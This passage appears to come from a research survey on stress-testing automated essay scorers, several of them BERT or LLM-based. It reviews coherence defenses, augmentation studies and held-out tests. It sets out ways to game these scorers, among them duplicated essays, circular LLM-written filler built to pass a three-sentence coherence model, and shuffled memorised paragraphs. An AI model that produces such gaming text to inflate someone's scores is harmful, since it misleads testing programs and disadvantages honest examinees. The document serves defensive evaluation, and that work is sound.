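A fixed set can prove that a scorer has a weakness, but it can't prove that a scorer has none. Let $F$ be the alterations in the set and $A$ all the alterations that an attacker could use. Since $F$ is part of $A$,

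$$\max_{a \in F}\ \text{gain}(a)\ \le\ \max_{a \in A}\ \text{gain}(a)$$

The test measures the left side. If the left side is large, the right side is at least as large, and the tester has found a real weakness. Ravindran and Choi found one using only duplication. If the left side is small, the right side can still be any size.

One of the five scorers in the toolkit study, built with a language model called BERT, was designed to resist gaming by well-written essays with their paragraphs in the wrong order and by essays on the wrong topic. But it gave BABEL's nonsense an average of 53 out of 60, more than any of the other four scorers did.

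Ravindran and Choi's test with fancy prose is a more subtle case, because the scorer passed. To imitate a test taker who memorises an impressive passage and adds it to any essay, they wrote three sentences, totalling 26 words, and put them at the end of every essay. The passage begins, "Conceptual dynamics often emerge through the oscillations of undefined frameworks." The mean score fell by 0.05, and they concluded that sophisticated but irrelevant sentences don't easily fool the model. They also called the passage arbitrary and the study preliminary.

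Ravindran and Choi tried only one paragraph, so their result is weaker than the large number of essays makes it look. With 10,356 essays and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.002, so they measured the effect of this paragraph very precisely. But their standard deviation describes how the effect varies between essays, while an attacker cares about how it varies between paragraphs.

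To see why, suppose that empty paragraphs change scores by −0.05 on average and that their effects follow a normal distribution. An attacker has an LLM write many of them and keeps the one that works best. The attacker's expected gain depends heavily on the spread, which is an assumption here:

| Standard deviation between paragraphs | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
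| 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.27 |
| 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.92 |

Searching is a waste of time in the top row, but in the bottom row it raises scores about as much as pasting in the essay twice. Ravindran and Choi's result fits all three rows equally well. A tester could tell the rows apart by trying perhaps 50 paragraphs on a few hundred essays, then checking the best one on new essays in case it did well by chance.

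An attacker would also vary what Ravindran and Choi kept constant. Their paragraph was unrelated to all of the essay questions, and they suggest that the model may have detected the mismatch. An attacker could use an LLM to write an equally empty paragraph about the actual question, make it longer, and place it in the middle of the essay.

Researchers who attack other text-scoring models search much harder than this. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results and models that rate LLM answers. The researchers' search could try 256 new versions of each text per round for up to 512 rounds, or about 131,000 versions. They found that smaller searches could make the models look more robust than they were.

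Ravindran and Choi's test of added vocabulary has a similar limit. They ranked words by how much more often each occurs in high-scoring essays than in low-scoring ones, then added ten random words from the top 100 to the end of the essay. The mean score fell by 0.09. Adding ten words typical of low-scoring essays, mostly misspellings, lowered it by 0.13. Because the two drops are similar, most of the drop may come from ending an essay with ten stray words of any kind. The test shows that adding a word list at the end doesn't help, but it doesn't cover a writer who works the same words into sentences.

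Knowing which words a scorer relies on can greatly change how well scrambled text scores. Scrambling all the words of an essay cost 2.10 points in Ravindran and Choi's study. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* estimated how much each word contributed to the score, then kept only the most influential 40% and shuffled them. In the printed examples, three scorers gave these scrambled texts 26, 15 and 5 out of 30, when the original had received 25, 16 and 4. These are a few examples from different models, so they don't show how often this method works, but they do show that a scorer can penalize random scrambling and still accept gibberish chosen with that scorer in mind.

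### Why fixed sets are still worth running

Testing with fixed sets costs little. A computer makes the alterations, nobody has to rate the results, and the tester doesn't need access to the scorer's internals. Walsh and Ivan calculated that about 500 responses were enough to estimate each effect with the precision they wanted. Ten alterations of 500 essays make 5,000 texts to score. At the list prices that Rangel and Davalos collected for open-weight LLMs, from about $0.12 to $7.20 per 1,000 essays, scoring them would cost between $0.58 and $36, so a developer has little excuse for not checking whether pasting in the essay twice raises the score.

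Fixed sets of altered essays are also repeatable, so results from different scorers can be compared. Walsh and Ivan tried duplication because Ravindran and Choi had found that it worked on DeBERTa, and this test revealed the difference between the two kinds of scorer. If each group had attacked its own scorer in its own way, a difference in the results could have reflected the attackers' skill.

Repeatability matters most when a scorer changes. A developer who retrains a scorer, rewrites its prompt or moves to a newer LLM can cause a regression, bringing back a weakness that an earlier version had fixed. A newer LLM can also be a worse scorer. Rangel and Davalos found that GLM-5.3 agreed with human raters less well than GLM-5.2 did, with a QWK of 0.50 against 0.60. Running the same altered essays after every update would show whether resistance to gaming had dropped too.

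For this purpose, the set should grow. Whenever an informed attacker finds a method that works, the developer can add it to the list as a rule, so that later versions have to resist it too. The developer should also keep some alterations out of the set used for repairs. Otherwise the scorer may learn to recognise those particular essays, and its results will improve even if a slightly different trick would still work.

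## Testing a coherence model against a writer who knows it

Farag and colleagues developed the best-documented coherence model for essay scoring. They trained and tested it on shuffled essays, so their test is a fixed perturbation set with a single alteration. But they published their formulas and code, so a tester can work out what a writer who has read them would do.

### From sentences to a coherence score

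The model first turns each sentence into a vector $s$ using an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order and updates a running summary after each one. The summary after the last word is $s$.

The model then takes every run of three neighbouring sentences: 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5, and so on. For the window that starts at sentence $j$, it joins the three vectors, applies two sets of learned weights, $W$ and $V$, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

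$$c_j = \text{sigmoid}\big(V \cdot \tanh(W * [s_j;\, s_{j+1};\, s_{j+2}])\big)$$

An essay of $N$ sentences has $T = N - 2$ windows, and its coherence score is their average:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} c_j$$

An earlier model by Li and Hovy multiplied the window scores, so one window scoring zero brought the whole text's score to zero. Farag and colleagues wanted to allow for degrees of coherence, so they averaged the scores instead. Averaging penalizes an honest writer less for one awkward transition, but it also lets a gamer make up for bad windows with good ones.

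### The essay score and the flag

A second LSTM predicts the essay score, $E$, also between 0 and 1. Farag and colleagues trained both parts together, with a shared layer of word vectors, on these labels:

| Training text | Label for the essay score | Label for the coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Real essay | Its human score | Its human score |
| Shuffled essay | The human score of the original | 0 |

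Teaching the scorer that a shuffled essay deserves full marks keeps the essay score unaffected by shuffling, so that a gap between the two scores reveals the shuffling. When Farag and colleagues instead set both labels to zero for shuffled essays, the scorer's QWK on real essays fell to 0.449, partly because it began to predict zero too often.

The system flags an essay if

$$E - C > \theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(E_i - C_i)$$

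The threshold $\theta$ is the average gap on $M$ shuffled essays from the development set, which Farag and colleagues kept out of training and used for tuning.

They made ten shuffled versions of each of 2,081 high-scoring essays in ASAP. Their main measure was pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the intact essay scores higher than the shuffled one. They computed it twice, comparing each intact essay first with only its own shuffled versions and then with every shuffled essay in the test data.

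| System | QWK on real essays | Accuracy against own shuffled versions | Accuracy against all shuffled essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay scorer alone | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Coherence model alone | not applicable | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Both, trained separately and then combined | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Both, trained together, with the flag | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The defense raised ranking accuracy from 0.430 to 0.770, and the small drop in QWK was not statistically significant. The defense wrongly flagged 0.382% of real essays, or about 50 if that rate holds for all 12,976 essays in ASAP.

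The coherence model alone was very good at telling an essay from its own shuffled versions (0.946), but much worse when the shuffled essay came from a different original (0.689). The second task is closer to real use, because a testing program never has an unshuffled original to compare with.

### How many shuffled essays escape

Farag and colleagues do not report what share of shuffled essays their rule flags, but their formula for the threshold allows an estimate. The threshold is the average gap among shuffled essays, so the rule flags only those with a larger gap than average. If four shuffled essays have gaps of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the threshold is 0.60 and the rule misses two of them. If the gaps are spread roughly symmetrically around their average, the rule misses about half of all shuffled essays.

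The ranking accuracy points the same way. A flagged essay gets zero, so its intact version outranks it. Let $f$ be the share of shuffled essays that the rule flags, and $r$ the ranking accuracy on the rest. Ignoring false flags,

$$0.770 = f + (1 - f)\,r$$

The rule therefore flags at most about 77% of shuffled essays, and it reaches that figure only if every unflagged one scores at least as well as its original. If $r$ is 0.43, as it was for the undefended scorer, the rule flags 60%. If $r$ is 0.5, it flags 54%. So the rule probably misses at least two in five shuffled essays, and those keep the high essay score that the scorer learned to give them.

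A developer could catch more by lowering the threshold and accepting more false flags. The false flag rate is 0.382%, so there seems to be room for this.

The rule also cannot flag essays with middling or lower scores. The coherence score can't go below zero, so the gap can't be larger than the essay score. With a threshold of 0.60, the system can never flag an essay with a predicted score of 0.60 or less, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A writer satisfied with a 4 could submit sentences in any order. This limit probably also helps keep the overall false flag rate low, but even if all of the roughly 50 false flags fell on the 2,081 high-scoring essays, the rate among those would be only 2.4%.

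### Adding a check for relevance

Shuffling is one alteration, and another obvious one is to submit a good essay on the wrong topic. Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, built a scorer that tries to detect both. It computes three scores, each with an LSTM that reads the essay sentence by sentence from beginning to end, so it has no three-sentence limit:

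- A semantic score, which predicts the human score.
- A coherence score, trained with a label of 0 for shuffled essays and the human score for real ones.
- A prompt-relevance score, for which the LSTM reads the question before the essay. Essays that answer a different ASAP question get a label of 0.

A second program, which combines many small decision trees, predicts the final score from these three scores and hand-made features such as length and the number of grammar errors. There is no explicit flag or threshold.

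Liu and colleagues added as many altered essays to the ASAP test data as there were real ones, each with a correct score of zero. The full system reached a QWK of 0.651 with shuffled essays, 0.883 with off-topic essays and 0.709 with a mixture. The semantic score alone reached only 0.119, 0.169 and 0.160. More than 82% of the altered essays scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These QWK figures mostly measure whether the system can separate altered essays from real ones. Suppose the real essays have an average human score of 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and an equal number of altered essays deserve 0. A scorer that gives every altered essay a 0 and every real essay a 6, regardless of quality, has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 20 expected by chance. Its QWK is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90 on the full set but 0 on the real essays alone.

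Liu and colleagues report a QWK of 0.773 on real essays alone, but they removed the coherence and relevance scores for that test. We therefore don't know how much the defense harms honest writers. They also made the altered test essays the same way as the altered training essays, so the results don't show how the system handles other kinds of gaming.

### The attack on paper

A writer who has read Farag and colleagues' paper knows that the coherence model learned to detect shuffled sentences, that it takes three sentences at a time, and that it averages the results. The obvious response is prose in which every sentence follows smoothly from the one before but the argument never advances. Here is an invented example, in answer to the question of whether schools should ban phones:

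> Phones in schools are an issue that many people care about. This issue matters because it affects students every day. Students who face it every day deserve a clear answer. A clear answer requires careful thought about phones. Careful thought shows how important the issue is. An issue this important deserves attention from every school.

Each sentence picks up a phrase from the previous one, yet the text never takes a position on a ban or gives a reason for one. An LLM could continue like this for 400 words. The six sentences make four windows. The table compares their scores with those of six sentences from a well-argued essay, first in order and then shuffled. The scores are made up, and the threshold is 0.60.

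| Text | Essay score | Window scores | Coherence score | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-argued essay | 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | Passes |
| The same essay, shuffled | 0.85 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Flagged |
| The phone text | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Passes |

The window scores for the phone text may be too high. Weak student essays also repeat themselves, and the coherence model was trained on real essays labelled with their human scores, so it might give the phone text a 0.40. But the essay scorer was trained on the same labels, so its score would probably be low too, and the gap would stay small. To trigger the flag, a text needs a high essay score and a very low coherence score, and the only training texts with that combination of labels were shuffled essays.

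This prediction could be wrong, because LLM prose differs from the school essays in ASAP and neural networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar text. The essay scorer might also give the phone text a low score, and the attack would then fail because of the scorer, not the defense. Only an experiment can settle this, and a literature search turned up no adaptive test of an essay scorer defended by a coherence model, though one may exist. Research on coherence models outside essay scoring does test parts of the prediction.

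### What models learn from shuffled text

Researchers have used shuffled text to test coherence models since 2008, usually with articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the shuffle test, a model must tell an original article from a version with its sentences in random order. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on this task and reached 97.8% accuracy, the highest to date. They argued, however, that the model had probably learned features specific to shuffling, and that researchers should use the test only on models that were not trained on shuffled text.

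Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, checked whether success on shuffled text carries over to other tasks. They took five coherence models trained on shuffled news and gave them pairs of translations of the same document, one by a person and one by a machine. In a separate study with 100 samples, people had consistently judged the human translation to be more coherent. The two models that were best at detecting shuffled text did worse than guessing on the translations:

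| Model | Shuffled news | Human or machine translation | The same, after retraining on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified model | 93.2% | 43.4% | 77.4% |
| Transferable model | 91.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |

Machine translations keep the sentences in their original order, as the phone text does, so a model that has learned to detect disorder does not flag them. However, the translations date from 2017 and 2018, and their faults included mistranslated words as well as weak connections between sentences. LLM filler has different faults. The improvement after retraining suggests that at least one of the models could learn to detect more than shuffling if it were trained on the right examples.

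A model might score text as coherent even when neighbouring sentences are unrelated. Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, took the first two sentences of short stories and either swapped them or replaced the second with one from another story. In one example, "Jasmine doesn't know how to play the guitar" came before a sentence about someone else's milk. Like the 2018 essay defense, one of the models they tested builds sentence vectors with an LSTM, scores groups of neighbouring sentences and averages the scores. It scored the original pair higher than the swapped pair 70.7% of the time, but higher than the unrelated pair only 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Extra training on unrelated pairs raised this to just 51.3%. Two human annotators averaged 94.5%.

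Farag and colleagues' 2020 study suggests that the model responds to grammatical patterns, such as a pronoun that comes before the name it refers to, and hardly at all to meaning. The essay defense may do better, since it was trained on essays and uses longer windows. But if it has the same weakness, an attacker could fool it with sentences that have little in common, as long as each one is grammatically phrased as a continuation.

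### Shuffling paragraphs to beat a three-sentence window

Laban and colleagues also made the shuffle test harder by moving blocks of sentences. They used GPT-2, a language model that had not been trained on shuffled text, and took the version to which GPT-2 gave the higher probability as its answer for which was the original. When they shuffled single sentences, GPT-2 was right 94.5% of the time on average across news, legal texts and Reddit posts. When they shuffled blocks of five sentences, average accuracy fell to 77.9%, and on Reddit posts it was 53.8%, hardly better than guessing. People who read the news articles were right 97.5% of the time with single sentences and 94% with blocks of five.

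GPT-2 could read far more than three sentences at once. A model limited to three-sentence windows should find shuffled blocks even harder to detect, because most windows fall inside a block and contain no break. A text of 20 sentences has 18 windows. Dividing it into four blocks of five creates three joins, each spanned by two windows, so shuffling the blocks disrupts at most six windows. If intact windows score 0.85 and disrupted ones 0.20, as in the table of made-up scores, the coherence score is 0.63. This is 0.22 below an essay score of 0.85, a gap far smaller than the threshold of 0.60.

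A coached candidate could carry out this attack without an LLM in the exam hall, by memorising several well-written five-sentence paragraphs and writing them out in any order. A human reader would notice that the essay doesn't hold together, as readers in Laban and colleagues' study did.

### Tests on essay scorers themselves

Two studies tested essay scorers that take coherence into account, though neither used an attack designed to get past a coherence defense. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, the BERT-based scorer that gave BABEL's nonsense an average of 53 out of 60 was a version of Liu and colleagues' system. It also gave the nonsense 10.8 on a scale from 2 to 12, and 26 out of 30 on another question. The altered essays in Liu and colleagues' training data were either shuffled or written for another question, and BABEL's essays are neither.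 However, the paper doesn't explain how the system was rebuilt, so the high scores could come from a fault in the copy.

Another scorer in the toolkit did better against BABEL. *SkipFlow* (2017) describes an LSTM scorer that compares its running summary at different points in the essay and uses the similarities as coherence features. It was designed to score more accurately, and it performed about 10% better than a plain LSTM on ASAP. It gave BABEL's nonsense an average of 6 on the question scored from 2 to 12 and 21.9 on the one scored out of 60. These were the lowest averages of the five scorers on those questions, but still far too high for meaningless text.

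*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) came closer to an informed attack on SkipFlow. Parekh, Singla and colleagues cut essays down to the 40% of words that contributed most to the score, as in *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*. On one ASAP question, SkipFlow scored 59% of the resulting jumbles higher than the full essays, by an average of 5.8% of the scale, and scored only 24% of them lower. Shuffling every word in an essay changed SkipFlow's score by about 7%.

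So a scorer can have coherence features and still depend very little on coherence. But SkipFlow has no rule for flagging essays, and Parekh and colleagues set out to explain its scores, not to defeat a defense. Farag and colleagues trained their coherence model to detect disorder, so it should be much better at rejecting a jumble of words, but the phone text and the memorised paragraphs are harder cases for it.

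### Whether LLM prose is coherent enough to pass

The attack assumes that the model will rate LLM prose as coherent, but there is some reason to doubt this. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ilinykh and colleagues asked several LLMs to write stories about sequences of film images and compared them with human stories about the same images. The human stories scored higher on a combination of five measures of narrative coherence.

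The result may not apply to argumentative essays, because their writers don't have to keep track of characters and events as writers of stories about pictures do. The LLMs in that experiment also weren't being used to raise a coherence score. An attacker could tell an LLM to begin each sentence with the idea that ended the previous one, and could use Farag and colleagues' code to check the drafts.

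The same experiment found that LLM stories were more predictable than human text. A coherence check that treats more probable text as more coherent, as Laban and colleagues did with GPT-2, could therefore rate LLM filler above an honest student's essay.

### What the designers claimed, and how they could improve it

Farag and colleagues can fairly reply to much of this that they claimed only to strengthen scorers against "adversarial input related to local aspects of coherence", by which they meant grammatical sentences that don't follow from each other. The phone text is locally coherent but lacks content, and they never said their defense would detect that. The problem they did address still exists. Even with Ravindran and Choi's more recent DeBERTa scorer, scores barely changed when they shuffled blocks of text.

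The reply works less well for memorised paragraphs in the wrong order. Those paragraphs are grammatical but do not follow from each other, so the claim covers them, at least where one paragraph meets the next. The estimate that about half of ordinary shuffled essays escape detection also concerns the kind of gaming that the defense is meant to catch. A testing program that adopts the defense needs to know whether gaming still raises scores, including kinds of gaming the designers left out.

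A better coherence model would help with some of these problems. In the 2020 study with story sentences, a model that used word vectors from BERT ranked the original above the unrelated pair 71% of the time, and 94.8% after extra training. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021) describes a model trained only on shuffled news that still did well on other coherence tests, including texts that people had made incoherent by changing a few words. So a model trained on shuffled text can detect more than shuffling. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) provides tests for separate aspects of coherence, such as the logical relations between events. A tester could run these before writing any gamed essays, to find out which aspects a model misses.

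None of this would necessarily catch the phone text, because its sentences do connect. A developer might add a check for repetition, but an LLM can easily reword a point. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) warns that the usual checks count repeated words and phrases and miss content repeated in different words.

A scorer could also judge the argument instead of the sentences. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) proposes a quality score that ignores fluency, because LLM text is nearly always fluent. An LLM judges coherence by looking for contradictions among claims, reasons and evidence, and separately judges whether the reasons support the claims. Each part gets 0, 0.5 or 1 and counts for half of the total. The phone text contradicts nothing, so it would probably get a 1 for coherence. If the judge found only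 partial problems with its reasoning, the text would get 0.5 for that part and 0.75 overall. Only the check on reasons could expose it, and an attacker who knew about this check could ask an LLM for a few plausible but empty reasons.

Testing the original defense would be fairly easy, because Farag and colleagues' code and the ASAP essays are public. A tester would need well-argued essays, the same essays with single sentences and then whole paragraphs shuffled, and circular essays like the phone text. An LLM should write both the well-argued and the circular essays, at the same length and on the same questions. Otherwise, the model could appear to detect empty arguments when it was only reacting to the difference between LLM and student prose. Blind human raters would then score all the essays, and the tester would report the share flagged and the score inflation for each group.

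## Testing scorers trained on simulated gaming

Augmentation changes the essay scorer itself, rather than adding a coherence model alongside it. The developer writes a generator, a program that produces gaming responses, and retrains the scorer on these labelled responses together with real ones. The developer then checks whether gaming still raises scores.

Worthless responses are easy to label, and Liu and colleagues gave every shuffled or off-topic essay a zero. Milder gaming deserves a smaller penalty. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra and colleagues averaged the points that survey participants took off for each type of alteration, then subtracted that average from the essay's original score. The penalty for bad grammar was two points for every essay.

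Labelling generated answers automatically becomes riskier as the generator improves. In a pilot for *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tried to generate wrong answers to school questions with a simple language model built from real student answers. They dropped the model because many of its answers had correct content. If they had labelled those answers zero and trained on them, the scorer would have learned to reject correct answers.

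### Matched and held-out tests

How to interpret the final check depends on where its gaming responses come from. In a matched test, the same generator produces the gaming responses for both training and testing. In a held-out test, the developer excludes one known type of gaming from training and tests on it.

A scorer can pass a matched test by learning patterns specific to the generator. Suppose a developer asks an LLM for 1,000 essays with no real content, and 900 of them open with the same stock phrase. The retrained scorer may just give low scores to essays with that opening. It would do very well on the next 1,000 essays from the same LLM, but fail if a writer deleted the phrase or used a different LLM.

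For LLM scorers, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends fine-tuning on a range of atypical responses with appropriate scores, then documenting how accurately the models score such responses. This check is a matched test if its responses come from the same generators as the training data.

### Nonsense answers to short questions

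Ding and colleagues worked with short answers to ten questions in science and English. They built 25 generators and produced 1,000 answers with each. Some strung together random letters or words, and others drew word sequences from real answers. One shuffled the words of correct answers. Another gave GPT-2 the first 5% of a student's answer and had it write the rest.

All of these answers deserved zero, and Ding and colleagues counted an answer as accepted if it got any credit. A scorer built on short sequences of letters and words accepted about 23% of them on average, and a neural scorer accepted about 47%. Acceptance reached 60% for answers with shuffled words. On one question, the first scorer accepted more than 90% of random strings of letters. "Nswvtnvakgxpm" got full marks because it contains letter pairs, such as "kg", that are common in correct answers.

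Ding and colleagues then added generated answers to the training data, one type at a time, and tested the retrained scorer on the other types as well. Shuffled answers worked best, raising the average rejection rate across all types of gaming, nearly all of which were missing from the training data, and doing the least harm to agreement with human scores on real answers. A shuffled answer contains all the right words, so a scorer can reject it only by using their order. This may be why the training also helped against other nonsense.

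Ding and colleagues concluded that augmentation helped considerably but did not solve the problem. Their retraining results cover only the scorer built on letter and word sequences, although the neural scorer was more vulnerable. They show most of the rates for individual attack types only in charts. They report that adding grammatical features to the scorer helped less against GPT-2 than against other gaming, because GPT-2's sentences were already grammatical. GPT-2's answers were a weak test, though. One included the claim that a panda "has to eat bamboo to be able to consume bamboo".

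A result for one question may not hold for another, or even for the same question with different training data. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) ran similar attacks in English, German, French and Spanish in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*. On one chemistry question, a scorer trained on all the American student answers rejected every answer made of random English words, while one trained on a random 300 of those student answers accepted every random-word answer.

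Their data also suggest that augmentation may work partly because it adds many zeros to the training data, making zero a more common score, whatever the added answers look like. On a physics question, scorers rejected at most 19% of random-word answers when fewer than a fifth of the training answers had scored zero, and at least 71% when about a third or more had. The pattern did not hold on the chemistry question, so the share of zeros can't be the whole explanation. A tester could check its effect by retraining a second copy of the scorer with the same number of extra zeros, all from ordinary wrong answers.

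### The medical-exam study

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues published results for both a matched and a held-out test. They built on a 2025 study by Baldwin and colleagues, who had tried six ways of answering a medical question without knowing the answer. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues report that the five methods that reused material from the question earned credit 6% to 16% of the time, while listing several answers, one of them correct, earned credit 57% of the time.

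The grader, ACTA, copies the mark of the most similar human-marked answer if the two are similar enough. The researchers had 36,735 responses from 24,235 examinees to 71 questions. In one question, a man has tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs, and the examinee must name the most likely diagnosis, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The three strategies that had fooled ACTA were copied words (14,657 simulated responses), ChatGPT summaries of the patient's case (573) and mixed answers (584). Mixed answers combine a correct answer with wrong ones, and the exam's rules count them as incorrect.

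For the matched test, they trained ACTA on 70% of the responses from each strategy and tested it on the rest. For the held-out test, they trained it on two strategies and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each strategy was held out once. The table gives the share of gaming responses that ACTA wrongly accepted.

| Strategy | Before training | Matched test | Held-out test | Share of the matched improvement kept |
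|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | none |
| Summaries | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 97% |
| Mixed answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 93% |

The last column compares the two improvements. If $a_0$ is the rate before training, $a_m$ the matched rate and $a_h$ the held-out rate, then

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{a_0 - a_h}{a_0 - a_m}$$

For summaries and mixed answers, ACTA did almost as well on the held-out strategy as on one it had trained on. The matched test used only about 172 summaries and 175 mixed answers, so the small differences could be due to chance.

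When copied words were the held-out strategy, however, ACTA accepted slightly more of them than it had before any training. A developer who ran only the matched test would have reported that augmentation cut wrong acceptance of copied words by almost three-quarters.

ACTA may have failed on copied words because it had too few gaming responses of any kind to train on. Only 1,157 remained when copied words were held out, compared with more than 15,000 when either of the other strategies was held out. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would show whether this was the reason.

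The strategies also overlap. A summary of a case reuses many of the question's words, so a training set with thousands of copied-word responses probably contains some close matches for it, and ACTA marks by finding close matches. The summaries were therefore closer to the training data than the label "held out" suggests.

In the held-out test, ACTA improved most against mixed answers, the most successful strategy, after training on the two weaker strategies. It got no better at rejecting copied words when its training data included mixed answers. These results don't support Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues' claim that training on mixed answers markedly improved ACTA's results against the other two strategies, while training on the weaker strategies helped less against mixed answers.

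Augmentation did little harm to honest examinees. On real responses, ACTA's F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, stayed at about 0.98.

### Combining models, and GPT-4

The researchers also retrained several language models that specialise in medical or scientific text, and combined their outputs with ACTA's. Ridge regression, which gives each model a weight, worked better than a majority vote. When the training data excluded the tested strategy, the combination wrongly accepted 4.0% of copied words, 2.9% of summaries and 6.8% of mixed answers.

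The combination improved results somewhat on copied words, where augmentation alone had not helped, but it did no better than augmentation alone on mixed answers. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues do not say which responses they used to set the weights. If these included responses from the held-out strategy, the test was not fully held out.

They also tried GPT-4 without retraining, giving it each question with a response and asking for a score. On 100 responses from each strategy, it wrongly accepted 11% of copied-word responses, 3% of summaries and 1% of mixed answers. The original ACTA had wrongly accepted mixed answers most often and copied words least often. When a response contained only general words from the question, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis itself and gave the examinee credit for it.

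These rates are rough. With 100 responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19% for copied words and as high as 5% for mixed answers. The researchers tried three prompts and report results only for the best one, which probably makes GPT-4 look a little better than it was. GPT-4 also made more mistakes on real answers, with 93% accuracy on a sample of 100.

### Why held-out attacks are not adaptive

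A held-out test is stronger evidence than a matched one, because the scorer can't pass it just by recognising responses from the generator used in its training. But the held-out strategy was not an adaptive attack, which must be designed to beat the retrained scorer. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues chose all three strategies before they retrained ACTA, and they generated the responses without checking which ones the new version still accepted.

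An attacker would start with the 6.7% of copied-word responses that got through. These may have something in common, such as a symptom that also appears in correct answers, and the attacker could write more responses like them.

The gaming responses that the scorer accepts may also be concentrated in a few questions. An average of 6.7% could mean that it accepts about one such response in 15 on every question, or that it accepts all of them on about five of the 71 questions and none on the rest. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plotted the responses to two questions according to how ACTA represents them. The gaming responses overlapped heavily with correct answers on one question and were fairly separate on the other, so questions seem to differ. An attacker who learned on which kinds of question the scorer accepts copied words could use the strategy only on those questions.

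Students can also do this kind of probing. In *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing put a short-answer grader into a university course on educational technology and asked the students to find answers it misjudged. If a developer retrained the grader on those answers and told the students what had changed, a second round would be an adaptive test.

### From short answers to essays

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their results apply to general writing assessment. One reason for doubt is that their grader only had to decide whether a response was correct, while an essay scorer has to lower the score by the right amount. Another is that ACTA relies on finding a similar marked answer, which is much easier for a diagnosis of a few words than for a 400-word essay.

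The strategies also carry over unevenly to essays. Words copied from the question can pad an essay, but mixed answers have no close equivalent, because an essay that considers several positions may be a good one. The closest match to an LLM-written essay with little content is the ChatGPT summary, which is fluent and on topic but doesn't answer the question. ACTA rejected 96% of the summaries even when they were held out of training, which is encouraging. But an empty essay is harder to separate from honest work, because it can take a position and offer weak reasons for it, whereas a summary of a patient's case usually contains no diagnosis.

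Kabra and colleagues tested augmentation directly on essay scorers, with less encouraging results. They retrained the scorers on an equal mix of original and altered responses, then tested them on the alteration used in training and on others. They call the improvement marginal even when the alteration was the same in training and testing. Altered responses that gained points gained less than before, and those that lost points lost more. But a larger share of altered responses gained points, which is worse by Kabra and colleagues' definition, unless their description contains an error.

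The labels on the altered essays may be part of the problem, because an altered essay is much harder to label than a wrong diagnosis. Survey participants disagreed about how much an alteration damaged an essay, and a fixed penalty ignores those differences. The scorer was therefore trained on labels that were often wrong by a point or more.

### LLM-written essays as training data

Developers have begun to add LLM-written essays to training data because human-scored essays are expensive. These essays are meant to provide more examples of ordinary student writing, not of gaming.

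Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses*, trained scorers with essays written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These scorers performed about as well as scorers trained on student essays, although results varied with the question and the size of the training set. Adding the generated essays could also reduce large gaps between human and machine scores for some groups of students.

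*Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (Wolfe and Barber, 2026) compared three ways of prompting an LLM to imitate student essays, and had human raters score the essays and judge their realism. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes an LLM fine-tuned to make the kinds of mistakes language learners do. With enough training data, scorers trained on the LLM's essays generally did better than those trained on conventional synthetic essays, but results were mixed with only 50 or 100 essays.

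All three studies use LLM-written essays as substitutes for honest work, which is nearly the opposite of training a scorer to resist gaming. If the LLM essays are more fluent than student essays with the same content, a developer who gives them the scores of the essays they imitate will label them slightly wrong. Wolfe and Barber's human ratings are a good way to catch this error.

Another study came closer to testing LLM-written gaming. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) describes a scorer with a built-in check for off-topic essays. Its designers tested it on essays that looked well written but were irrelevant to the question, generated by two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. An attacker with a current LLM could easily stay on topic.

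A literature search found no study that trained an essay scorer on LLM-written gaming and then tested it on gaming from a different LLM, though one may exist. Such a test would need four groups of new essays:

| Test essays | Score they deserve | What a wrong score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Empty essays from the LLM used in training | Low | Augmentation failed even in a matched test |
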